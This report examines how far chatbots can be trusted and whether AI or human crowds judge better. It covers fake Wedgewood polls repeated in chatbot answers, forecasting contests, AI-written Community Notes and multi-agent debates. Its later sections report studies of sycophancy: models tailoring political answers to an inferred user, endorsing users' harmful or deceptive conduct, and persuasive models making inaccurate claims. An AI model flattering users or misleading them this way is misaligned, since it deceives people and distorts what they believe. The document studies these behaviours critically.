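Errors do less harm if readers doubt or check what they read. In a survey of 4,189 British adults for Which?'s *Can you trust AI*, about half of those who used AI said they trusted its information to a great or reasonable extent, and two-thirds of frequent users said the same. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on links.

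The broadcasters' journalists also found that checking a single answer could take several hours. Some complained that Perplexity listed too many sources to be useful. Reviewers at Deutsche Welle, the German international broadcaster, wrote that the answers were convincing at first and that they noticed factual errors and missing nuances only when they looked more closely.

News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that in Forum AI's study, the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. Length could explain part of this, because an answer that makes more claims is more likely to contain an error, even if each claim is just as accurate.

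These findings suggest, but don't prove, that readers take polished answers for reliable ones. People might instead trust chatbots because earlier answers were usually right. To isolate the effect of presentation, researchers would have to show people the same true and false claims in answers of varying length and polish, then compare which claims they believed.

Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes another explanation from the International AI Safety Report, which is that people follow bad advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. If so, adding more links to an answer may not help much.

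Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer when the user asks them to look at the evidence and sources again. Opening the cited page also helps, but only if the page is accurate.

### The Wedgewood polls

In 2026, a firm calling itself Wedgewood Polls published invented results for American elections. Its first poll, on the Louisiana Senate primary, appeared in June, and a series on the general election followed. *The New York Times* and several sites that collect polls included Wedgewood's figures.

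One of those sites, FiftyPlusOne, examined raw data that Wedgewood had shared on 15 October and asked the firm for comment. On 20 October, Wedgewood admitted it had no real data behind most of its releases. Greene (2026) reports in *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* that the firm called this an "experimental project" to expose weaknesses in the polling industry.

By then, the figures had also appeared in chatbot answers. Since July, an organisation called Innovating for the Public Good had been putting voters' common questions about 63 competitive races to six AI products and ordinary Google Search. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found Wedgewood's figures in 869 of the 151,872 answers searched, covering 15 races.

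| Product | Answers with Wedgewood figures |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 298 |
| ChatGPT | 258 |
| Claude | 147 |
| Perplexity | 79 |
| Google Search, ordinary results | 41 |
| Google AI Mode | 33 |
| Gemini | 13 |

The 869 answers are only about 0.6% of the total, but most of the others were about races in which Wedgewood's figures never appeared. In the Georgia races, 34 of the 122 answers with Wedgewood figures presented them as the latest poll, and none that Innovating for the Public Good reviewed included any doubts about the pollster. The count for ordinary Google results was low, but people who used them could still click on a link and find the fake poll on the page.

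None of the answers cited Wedgewood's own website. Most cited sites that collect polls, such as 270toWin, which appeared in 481 answers. An auditor who checked only whether the citation backed the claim would have passed many of these answers, because the figures appeared on the cited pages. Asking a second chatbot might not have helped either, since it could have taken the same figures from another of these sites.

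The chatbots mostly repeated a mistake that human institutions had already made. The invented polls may have done damage independently of the chatbots. *New fake polling scandal riles Democrats ahead of midterm elections* (Antle, 2026) reports that Mallory McMorrow, a former Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called her campaign a victim of bogus polling. She said the false figures drove away donors and contributed to her withdrawal, according to *‘It killed us’* (Shmilovitz, 2026). Their effect would be hard to separate from that of her genuine standing with voters.

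The sites could correct their pages once the fraud came out, and Decision Desk HQ removed 17 Wedgewood polls from its averages. A chatbot that searches the web should then stop finding the figures on those pages, but people who had already read its answers would not receive a correction. FiftyPlusOne exposed the fraud because it had the raw data, which neither chatbot users nor readers of the poll averages could have checked.

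## When does a crowd beat a model?

Pooling judgements corrects mistakes only if the judges make different ones. Chatbots that search the same websites can all repeat the same fake poll, and people who all read one newspaper can all repeat its errors. A large crowd can therefore be less useful than a small one whose members know different things.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, calculated how likely a majority vote is to be right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number of voters, n, each choose the correct one with probability p, independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right is then:

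P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a vote among 11 people gives the right answer about 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 people about 98% of the time. The probability approaches 1 as the crowd grows.

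If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 people gives the right answer about 2% of the time. In the invented example of the crime figures, where most people believed a false claim, asking more people would make the wrong result more likely.

The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer, which excludes whether the state should pay for childcare. And it requires independent voters, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. People who consult the same good source can each become more accurate and still make the majority less accurate. Suppose 40 of the 101 people repeat what a chatbot tells them, and the chatbot is right 90% of the time. Each of the 40 is now much more likely to be right. But when the chatbot is wrong, 51 of the other 61 voters would have to be right to outvote its followers, which almost never happens. The majority is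 therefore right only about 90% of the time, down from 98%.

### Why disagreement helps an average

When a question asks for a number, such as the cost of a bypass, a crowd can average its guesses. If g is one person's guess, ḡ is the average guess and θ is the true value, then:

(ḡ − θ)² = average of (g − θ)² − average of (g − ḡ)²

The squared error of a crowd's average guess equals the average squared error of its members' guesses minus the variance of those guesses. Suppose a bypass will cost £100 million, and three residents guess £70 million, £100 million and £160 million. In millions of pounds, their squared errors are 900, 0 and 3,600, which average 1,500, and the variance of their guesses is 1,400. Their average guess is 110, so its squared error is 100, which equals 1,500 minus 1,400.

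This is true of any set of guesses, independent or not. Because a variance can't be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. An individual member can still beat the crowd, as the resident who guessed 100 did.

Variety is useful only if it doesn't make the individual guesses too inaccurate. If a fourth resident guesses 200, the variance rises from 1,400 to about 2,570, but the average squared error rises from 1,500 to 3,625, and the crowd's estimate moves from 110 to 132.5. A model that gives the same estimate every time has a variance of zero, so averaging a thousand of its replies doesn't reduce the error.

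### Errors that judges share

Two judges who learned from the same sources tend to be wrong about the same things. Suppose n judges are equally good and have no bias, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many questions. If s is the typical size of one judge's error and r is the correlation between the errors of any two judges, the variance of their average is:

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

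The formula comes from adding n variances of s² to n(n − 1) covariances of rs² and dividing the sum by n². Its square root is the typical error of the average. Adding judges shrinks the part divided by n but not the remaining rs², so even a very large crowd has a typical error of at least s√r.

If a thousand people each have a typical error of 10, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of their average is 100 × (0.1 + 0.0009), or 10.09, and its typical error is about 3.2. If twenty models each have a typical error of 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of their average is 16 × (0.6 + 0.02), or 9.92, and its typical error is about 3.1. The people make much bigger mistakes than the models, but more of their mistakes cancel in the average. The crowd's average is as accurate as that of about ten independent people, and the models' average is only as accurate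 as that of about 1.6 independent models.

With these invented numbers, 16 people are enough to beat a single model, but adding a million more people to the first thousand would hardly help.

A bias that all the models share increases their typical error because its square is added to the variance, as with the silicon sample's lean towards Republicans. If all twenty models overestimate by 3, their typical error rises from 3.1 to about 4.3, and eleven people without the bias would be more accurate. The public can have biases too. If the thousand people all overestimated by 6, as people might when they judge crime from the same alarming headlines, their typical error would be 6.8 and the models would be much more accurate.

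*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models, which gave the same wrong answers far more often than chance would explain. The more accurate models did so most often. So as models improve, a second model may become less useful as a check on the first, even though both are right more often.

A crowd is most likely to beat models when its members hold different pieces of information that nobody has written down. Residents who each know the traffic on their own street could together estimate a bypass's effects better than twenty models that rely on the same consultant's report. Models have the advantage when most people share a misconception and the correct figure is easy to find.

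### Forecasting against professionals

Forecasting contests are a useful test because nobody can look up the answers beforehand, but forecasts can be checked later. The platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that use language models and usually search the news before forecasting. In spring 2026, the two teams forecast the same 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. For a yes-or-no question, a team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

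The head-to-head score for such a question is:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred, so a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave that outcome 60%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
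| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that if the professionals and the bots were equally good, a gap of 0.26 points or more would appear by chance about 94% of the time. The comparison could still have missed a real difference, because there were few questions and the scores varied a lot. In spring, for example, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

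The best individual professionals still have a small lead. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

Large teams of bots did worse than small ones. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the best ten. In the spring, the best bot scored −4.51 by itself and teams of two to ten scored around −2, but teams larger than ten did worse. The weaker bots added more error than useful variety. Many of the weaker bots were probably wrong in the same direction, since a few wild guesses barely move a median.

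Builders of good forecasting bots already try to reduce correlated errors. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, recommends combining three to seven forecasts from different families of models. The builder of one successful bot added Grok because its errors correlated only weakly with those of the other models. Giving one model several personalities brought little or no improvement in two small tests. In Yao's study, assigning roles to models broadened the opinions they expressed, but playing several roles doesn't give a model more knowledge of what will happen.

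### Skilled forecasters and the public

Metaculus chose its ten professionals for their record, so a tie with them does not show how the public would compare. The closest available comparison is ForecastBench, a separate contest that includes the median forecast of ordinary members of the public. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this forecast ranked second in late 2024, behind only the superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier contests), but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. Many models now forecast better than the public on the kind of question used in ForecastBench.

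By July 2026, several AI systems also had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute, which runs the contest, had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with systems answering newer questions. It says the method grows less reliable over time.

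Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price gives a rough probability. The price pools the judgement of a crowd, and ForecastBench shows it to some of the entrants. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than they would have done by copying the price. None clearly beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

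In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment asks whether the leading systems forecast independently or just combine market prices "with extra steps". Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. But the question matters because a model that repeats market prices can be very accurate without adding anything to what the crowd already knew, and it would lose that accuracy if the traders left. The Metaculus comparison provides better evidence of independent skill because the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, although they could look for market prices elsewhere.

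Crowds of volunteers and traders have a good forecasting record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The collective forecasts were generally well calibrated, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, and adding more forecasters with the same bias wouldn't correct this.

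In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete individually. On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes led the summer contest with about 661 points, and a person was second with 621. De Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes such agents.

The Cup's human entrants are volunteers interested in forecasting, and they vary in commitment. In the spring Cup, a simple bot using Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd against all 1,130 people. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it below the middle of that group.

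Human forecasters use language models too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24–28%. If a whole crowd used the same assistant, each person's error would fall, but their errors would probably become more correlated. In a crowd of a thousand, if the typical person's error fell from 10 to 7.5 but the correlation rose from 0.1 to about 0.18, the crowd's average forecast would be no more accurate than before.

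Contests also leave out many of the forecasts that matter in public debate. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI systems equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions. But he lists conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges. Policy disputes often depend on such forecasts. If a council builds a bypass, people can measure the traffic afterwards, but they can't see what would have happened without it. So neither a crowd nor a model can build up a simple record of accuracy on these questions.

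### How Community Notes counts agreement

Fact-checking on social media requires quicker answers. Community Notes, a system on X, lets users propose short notes, with sources, that correct a post or add context. Other users rate the notes, and X publishes those that people with different viewpoints find helpful.

X doesn't simply count votes. Its program looks at everyone's past ratings and estimates the five quantities in this formula that best explain them:

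rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

If left-leaning users like a note and right-leaning users don't, the program attributes most of the pattern to the note's slant. A note gets a high helpfulness score only if it has good ratings that the raters' viewpoints can't explain.

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. All 80 on the left and none on the right find the first note helpful, so it gets 80% of the vote. Seventy percent of each group find the second helpful, so it gets 70%. A simple vote count would favour the first note, while X's method, known as bridging, favours the second because it has support on both sides.

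Bridging is a way to deal with correlated errors. Like-minded people can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who usually differ. The method can still fail if both sides share a false belief. It can also keep an accurate note hidden because one side dislikes its content.

The notes that pass are usually sound. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research finding that notes and professional fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed, and that medical professionals judged 98% of notes on Covid-19 vaccines accurate. The crowd's main weakness is speed. Notes have typically appeared after a post had already received about 80% of its likes, replies and other engagement, and the system's gradual rollout only slightly reduced overall engagement with misinformation.

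### When a model writes the note

X has allowed AI programs to write notes since July 2025. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed this division of work, in which people and models both write notes but only people rate them, with the expectation that the combination would work better than either alone.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested a model's notes in real use. Their system searched the web and X, decided whether there was enough evidence for a note, then wrote and checked it. Between November 2025 and January 2026 it published 1,614 notes, which X labelled as AI-written. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 notes that people wrote about the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 users.

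Raters generally preferred the model's notes, and their comments suggest they found the language more neutral and the sources better. Li and Bakker scored each rating as 0 for unhelpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 1 for helpful. In an analysis by political group, the model's notes scored about 0.10 higher among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones, although bridging is meant to win support across political groups.

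The model did best on posts about health, medicine and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

X nevertheless published a smaller share of the model's notes, 13% compared with 18% of the human ones. This was partly because AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes often came later and received fewer ratings, a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes. The program lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. To remove this disadvantage, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The model's notes then scored slightly higher on average, 0.21 compared with 0.18, but the difference in the share that would have been published was small enough to be due to chance.

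These ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, not whether it was true. A well-written note with a subtle error could score highly, just as readers of chatbot answers often miss mistakes in polished text. But the result suggests that models can do much of the slow work of finding sources and drafting notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) similarly found that AI notes complemented human ones by improving speed and increasing the number of helpful notes.

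Letting models rate the notes is harder to justify than letting them write the notes. If the same few models did both, they might miss their own errors. In the study by Renault and colleagues, Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on a post only about half the time. Readers can treat such disagreement as a reason to look further, but it doesn't show which model is right.

### Models that discuss a question with each other

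Some developers have several models discuss a question, hoping the models will catch one another's mistakes. Fadel and colleagues tested whether models keep separate opinions in such discussions. In each of 108 discussions, 25 agents ran on the same small open model. Each had a role, such as nurse or accountant, and a starting opinion on abortion, climate policy, immigration or whether politics should move left. Twelve agents started on each side and one started neutral.

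Over ten rounds, the agents wrote arguments after reading others' arguments from the previous round. Another model scored each argument from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for). The researchers also ran the same agents alone, letting each see only its own earlier replies, to measure how much variety the agents would lose without discussion.

| What each agent read | Average loss of variance after ten rounds |
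|---|---|
| Only its own replies | 44% |
| About six others, mostly near neighbours | 70% |
| About seven others, mostly in its own half of the group | 82% |
| All 24 others | 86% |

In 98 of the 108 discussions, the groups ended with less variety of opinion than the same agents working alone. The groups became more extreme instead of settling on a compromise. Their average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78, while it fell to 0.60 among agents working alone. In 53 discussions, every agent that still had an opinion ended on the same side, even though the sides had started equal. A user who saw 25 agents agree would probably think the answer was much more certain than it was.

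The agents all ran on models far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, and each group used only one model. Agents running on different companies' models might keep more of their differences. The scoring was also imperfect, matching a human reader's label exactly for 62% of the texts and coming within one step on a seven-step scale for 93%.

Who talks to whom also affects whether opinions converge. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had agents debate in pairs about the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. An agent that accepted its opponent's argument moved one step towards the opponent's opinion, and one that rejected it moved a step away. Opinions converged more easily when agents often met others who disagreed with them, while different opinions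 could survive when agents mostly met those who shared their own. The two language models in the study also behaved differently in similar networks.

This may explain why splitting the group into halves gave so little protection in the experiment by Fadel and colleagues. They didn't sort the halves by opinion, so agents who disagreed still read each other's arguments.

Fadel and colleagues also tried three ways to preserve variety. The most successful removed names, merged nearly identical arguments, and had each agent answer twice, with a different side's arguments first each time. The agent changed its opinion only if both answers moved in the same direction. The number of discussions in which every agent with an opinion ended on the same side fell from 53 to 5. But the remedies mostly delayed the loss of half the variance by about one round.

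None of these questions had a correct answer, so the experiments can't show whether discussion makes models less accurate. Fadel and colleagues cite other work in which debate between models improved their reasoning and factual accuracy. Discussion clearly helps when one model points out a mistake in another's arithmetic. But agreement after a discussion isn't new evidence. If the three residents who guessed 70, 100 and 160 talked until they all said 110, their average individual error would fall and their disagreement would disappear, but the crowd's estimate would still be wrong by £10 million. Anyone using several models as separate judges should record each model's answer before showing it the others' answers.

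## Do models draw users together or agree with each of them?

Pooling judgments works best when the judges disagree, but the hopeful case for language models depends on people disagreeing less after using them. Matthews and Williams expect chatbots to bring their users' beliefs closer together. This requires chatbots to give similar answers to people with different opinions, and those people to move towards the answers. Sycophancy and personalisation could make the answers differ, and users may resist persuasion.

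In Burn-Murdoch's simulation, each user moved a fixed share of the way towards the chatbot's answer. If two real people did the same, the gap between their opinions would shrink when the chatbot's answers to them were closer together than their opinions, and grow when the answers were further apart. A chatbot can therefore adapt its answers to each user to some extent and still draw users together.

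### Answers that depend on the user

Early chatbots readily agreed with opinions put to them. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots, all now obsolete, 333 opinions adapted from tweets on subjects such as abortion and feminism. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios ranging from 1.6 to 6.2 across the five.

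Timoneda's 2026 audit is a better guide to current systems. In most of its 7,500 conversations, a scripted user revealed a political position through small talk before asking the test question. The scripts for each topic differed only in the user's views, so any consistent difference in the answers came from those views.

On abortion, every system except GPT usually declined to take a position, whether or not the user had revealed any views. When the systems did take a position, it usually depended on who was asking. The table shows average positions for four of the systems, where 0 means abortion should always be illegal and 10 means it should always be legal.

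| System | Answers that took no position | Lowest average for any group of users | Highest average for any group of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 |

Gemma never took a position. Claude took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else.

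Such answers draw users together only if the answers are closer to each other than the users are. Suppose one user is at 2 on the scale and another is at 8, and each moves a tenth of the way towards the answer they get. If the first user got GPT's lowest average and the second got its highest, the gap between them would fall from 6 to about 5.8. With DeepSeek's, it would grow to about 6.2, because its answers are further apart than the users. A single answer for both would reduce the gap to 5.4.

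Chatbots can also take sides before anyone asks them to. DeepSeek declined to answer most direct questions about abortion, but only after replying to four statements of the user's views. Its replies to the fourth statement averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. A test that recorded only the answer to the final, direct question would not detect this difference.

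The results were very different on climate change. For GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral, the average answers to strong sceptics and to people who strongly accepted the science differed by less than 0.2 points out of 10. Gemma stayed with the scientific consensus when it answered but often declined to answer sceptics. Grok was the main exception. Its answers averaged 9.64 with no information about the user and 6.78 for strong sceptics, and about a quarter of its answers to sceptics took their side outright. In the Global Witness test, Grok also gave worse climate answers to a user who distrusted scientists. All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a user who had expressed sympathy for the Nazi period.

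So on questions that evidence has largely settled, most of these systems meet the first condition for convergence. They don't reliably meet it on abortion, where a user can't look up the right answer and is least able to tell that another user got a different answer.

How a model adapts to users can change from one version to the next. Timoneda had run the same abortion conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. Grok 3 adapted to users on both sides, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. If refusals count as 5, the two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72, so comparing only the averages would have shown little change.

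### Labels, opinions and memory

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the question began "As a conservative Republican" and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

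The smaller rise is partly a ceiling effect, since a share that starts at 77% can rise by only 23 points but fall by 77. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models also assume by default that an unidentified user wants a left-leaning answer. They asked the models which option the person asking would like to hear. The models chose the one Democrats prefer 75% of the time with no information about the user, and 87% of the time when the user was a progressive Democrat. These answers may not reflect what drives the models' behaviour, but if they do, part of the leftward lean in the usual tests is sycophancy towards an imagined researcher.

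These multiple-choice questions came with a blunt political label, and few people introduce themselves with one. In Timoneda's longer conversations, GPT gave strong conservatives a compromise on abortion rather than a conservative answer. The tests with labels show how far the models can shift, but the models may usually shift less.

A model can also respond differently to a user's political label than to their stated opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas. They described the user as a member of a political group, had the user argue for one side, or did both. All 13 models shifted towards the views typical of the group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. But the models that shifted most in response to a label tended to shift least in response to an opinion. Kimi-K2.5, from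 a Chinese developer, shifted strongly with the label but moved against the user's stated opinion, so it would have looked independent in a test that used only stated opinions.

Fu and colleagues also had other models judge whether each answer left out one side's facts or arguments. They found such omissions in 9% of answers when the answering model had no information about the user, 20% when it had only a label and 28% when it had only an opinion. A user may therefore see a narrower range of views simply because a chatbot has inferred their politics. The model judges' scores for political lean correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63), so the exact figures are uncertain.

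Many chatbots now keep a profile of each user from earlier conversations, which could supply such a label even if the user doesn't mention politics again. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that these memory profiles were often associated with more agreement, but not in GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Memory need not lead to flattery, since a chatbot could use hospital examples for a nurse and still give the same verdict on a policy as it gives everyone else.

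### A crowd's verdict on personal conflicts

People also ask chatbots who is right in a quarrel. On the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose writers the voters had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

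In an example from The Decoder, someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The 51% figure does not prove sycophancy by itself. The researchers chose only posts where the crowd had judged the user to be in the wrong, so any disagreement with the crowd counted as siding with the user, and a model answering at random would have scored 50%. Their other tests make flattery a more likely explanation. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so much more often. The models also endorsed 47% of actions that involved harm, deception or breaking the law, such as copying a former supervisor's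 signature onto a document. A stronger test would describe each quarrel once from each side and count how often a model told both people they were right.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four conflicts and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set to approve or disapprove of their actions.

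| | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| How far in the right people felt, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 1.5 to 2.0 points higher after approval | 1.0 point higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, on the same scale | 1.0 to 1.5 points lower after approval | 0.5 points lower |

Most of these results are about intentions, and the researchers did not check whether participants apologised outside the study. The closest measure of behaviour was an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person. In these letters, 75% of people who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

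Because no group received a neutral reply, the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologise. Either way, people moved towards the answer they got, which is the second condition for convergence. Two neighbours quarrelling over a fence may both become less willing to compromise if they each consult a chatbot that takes the user's side. If they read the same verdict from a crowd instead, at least one of them will learn that the crowd disagrees with them.

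People also rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher for quality and said they were more likely to return for similar advice. In one experiment, participants who were told the reply came from AI trusted it less than those told it came from a person, but flattery affected their judgement just as much. The preference for flattery weakens Williams's argument that commercial competition favours accuracy, at least when customers ask about their own conduct.

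### Models told to persuade

Most of the evidence that chatbots can change political opinions comes from models instructed to persuade. The 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, according to Timoneda, but the model was instructed to argue against the theory. An ordinary chatbot might also argue against a theory that a user mentioned, or it might change the subject.

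Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, which Burn-Murdoch used to justify the weight in his simulation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they told models to persuade British adults of a chosen position, then compared people's agreement with that of a control group on a scale of 0 to 100. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes and moved people by about 9 points. People who had disagreed at the start moved by about 15 points, though they had more room to move. Among participants contacted again after a month, 36–42% of the effect remained.

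The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Giving it personal information about the user increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. Personalisation may therefore affect what a chatbot says more than how convincing it is.

The extra information was often wrong. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, of which about 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation had about one inaccurate claim, because it contained fewer claims and a smaller share of them were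 wrong.

The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. A model told to produce many facts seems to run out of true ones.

Chatbots can also shift opinions about well-known candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

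Persuasive models can draw people together or push them apart. If everyone talks to the same model, their opinions should converge on its position. But if each party sends its supporters a chatbot that argues for the party line, supporters of different parties will move apart.

Some people may also become more set in their views when a chatbot contradicts them. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. People with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while some with more extreme views became more entrenched. If that happened widely, chatbots would bring moderates closer together without moving people at the extremes. The finding comes from reading the conversations, and the researchers call it exploratory. In the much larger British experiments, the people who disagreed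 at the start moved the most on average.

### Chatbots as a source of information

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics want information. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared this use with web search in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 1,147 British adults to rate true and false claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again.

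Chatbot users and search users both came to believe the true claims more and the false claims less. The estimated difference in learning between the groups was close to zero, but the study could not rule out that chatbots were about a third less effective than search, or about 50% more effective. The chatbot users finished about 10% sooner.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey report a similar result from two nationally representative American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not noticeably more than people who used Google.

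Neither study compared chatbots with social media, the comparison that Matthews and Williams make. Someone who researches immigration with a search engine is already doing better than someone who reads whatever appears in a feed. These results suggest that chatbots would improve on the feed about as much as search does.

Political opinions also shifted in the British study. After researching a topic, participants agreed slightly more with progressive statements about it and slightly less with conservative ones, whichever tool they had used. The shift therefore seems to have come from the information they found or from the choice of claims, rather than from chatbots in particular. It also does not show convergence, because people remain as far apart as before if they all move the same distance in the same direction.

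Luettgau and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with instructions to support whatever the user already believed, and it changed people's beliefs no more than the ordinary version did. The study measured something different from Cheng and colleagues' study, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other. People have more reason to welcome flattery about a quarrel than about a crime statistic, and Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval rather than with a chatbot's usual manner.

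An average could also have hidden the effect. Suppose a flattering chatbot makes 100 people who believe a true claim more certain of it, and 100 people who doubt it more doubtful by the same amount. Average belief in the claim stays the same, while the two groups move apart. The study's measure of extremism would also have missed this, because it counted people who switched sides. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues that did find an effect of this kind, as its title states: *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*.

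### Why most people's politics may change little

Even a chatbot that could change minds might rarely do so. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI is more likely to reinforce people's existing habits than to transform them, because most people will keep consuming little political news and lasting changes of opinion are hard to produce on a large scale. The paper predicts larger effects elsewhere, such as from governments building their preferred accounts of events into the models they control.

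Evidence on ordinary use supports this view. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that looking up information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5% of what users asked for in political conversations. Much of this involved dealing with public institutions. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a benefits form is using it for something political, but is not looking for an argument about the welfare state. In the British survey that accompanied the experiments on web search, 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in 2024. Most of these users said it did not influence how they intended to vote, though people may not notice such influence.

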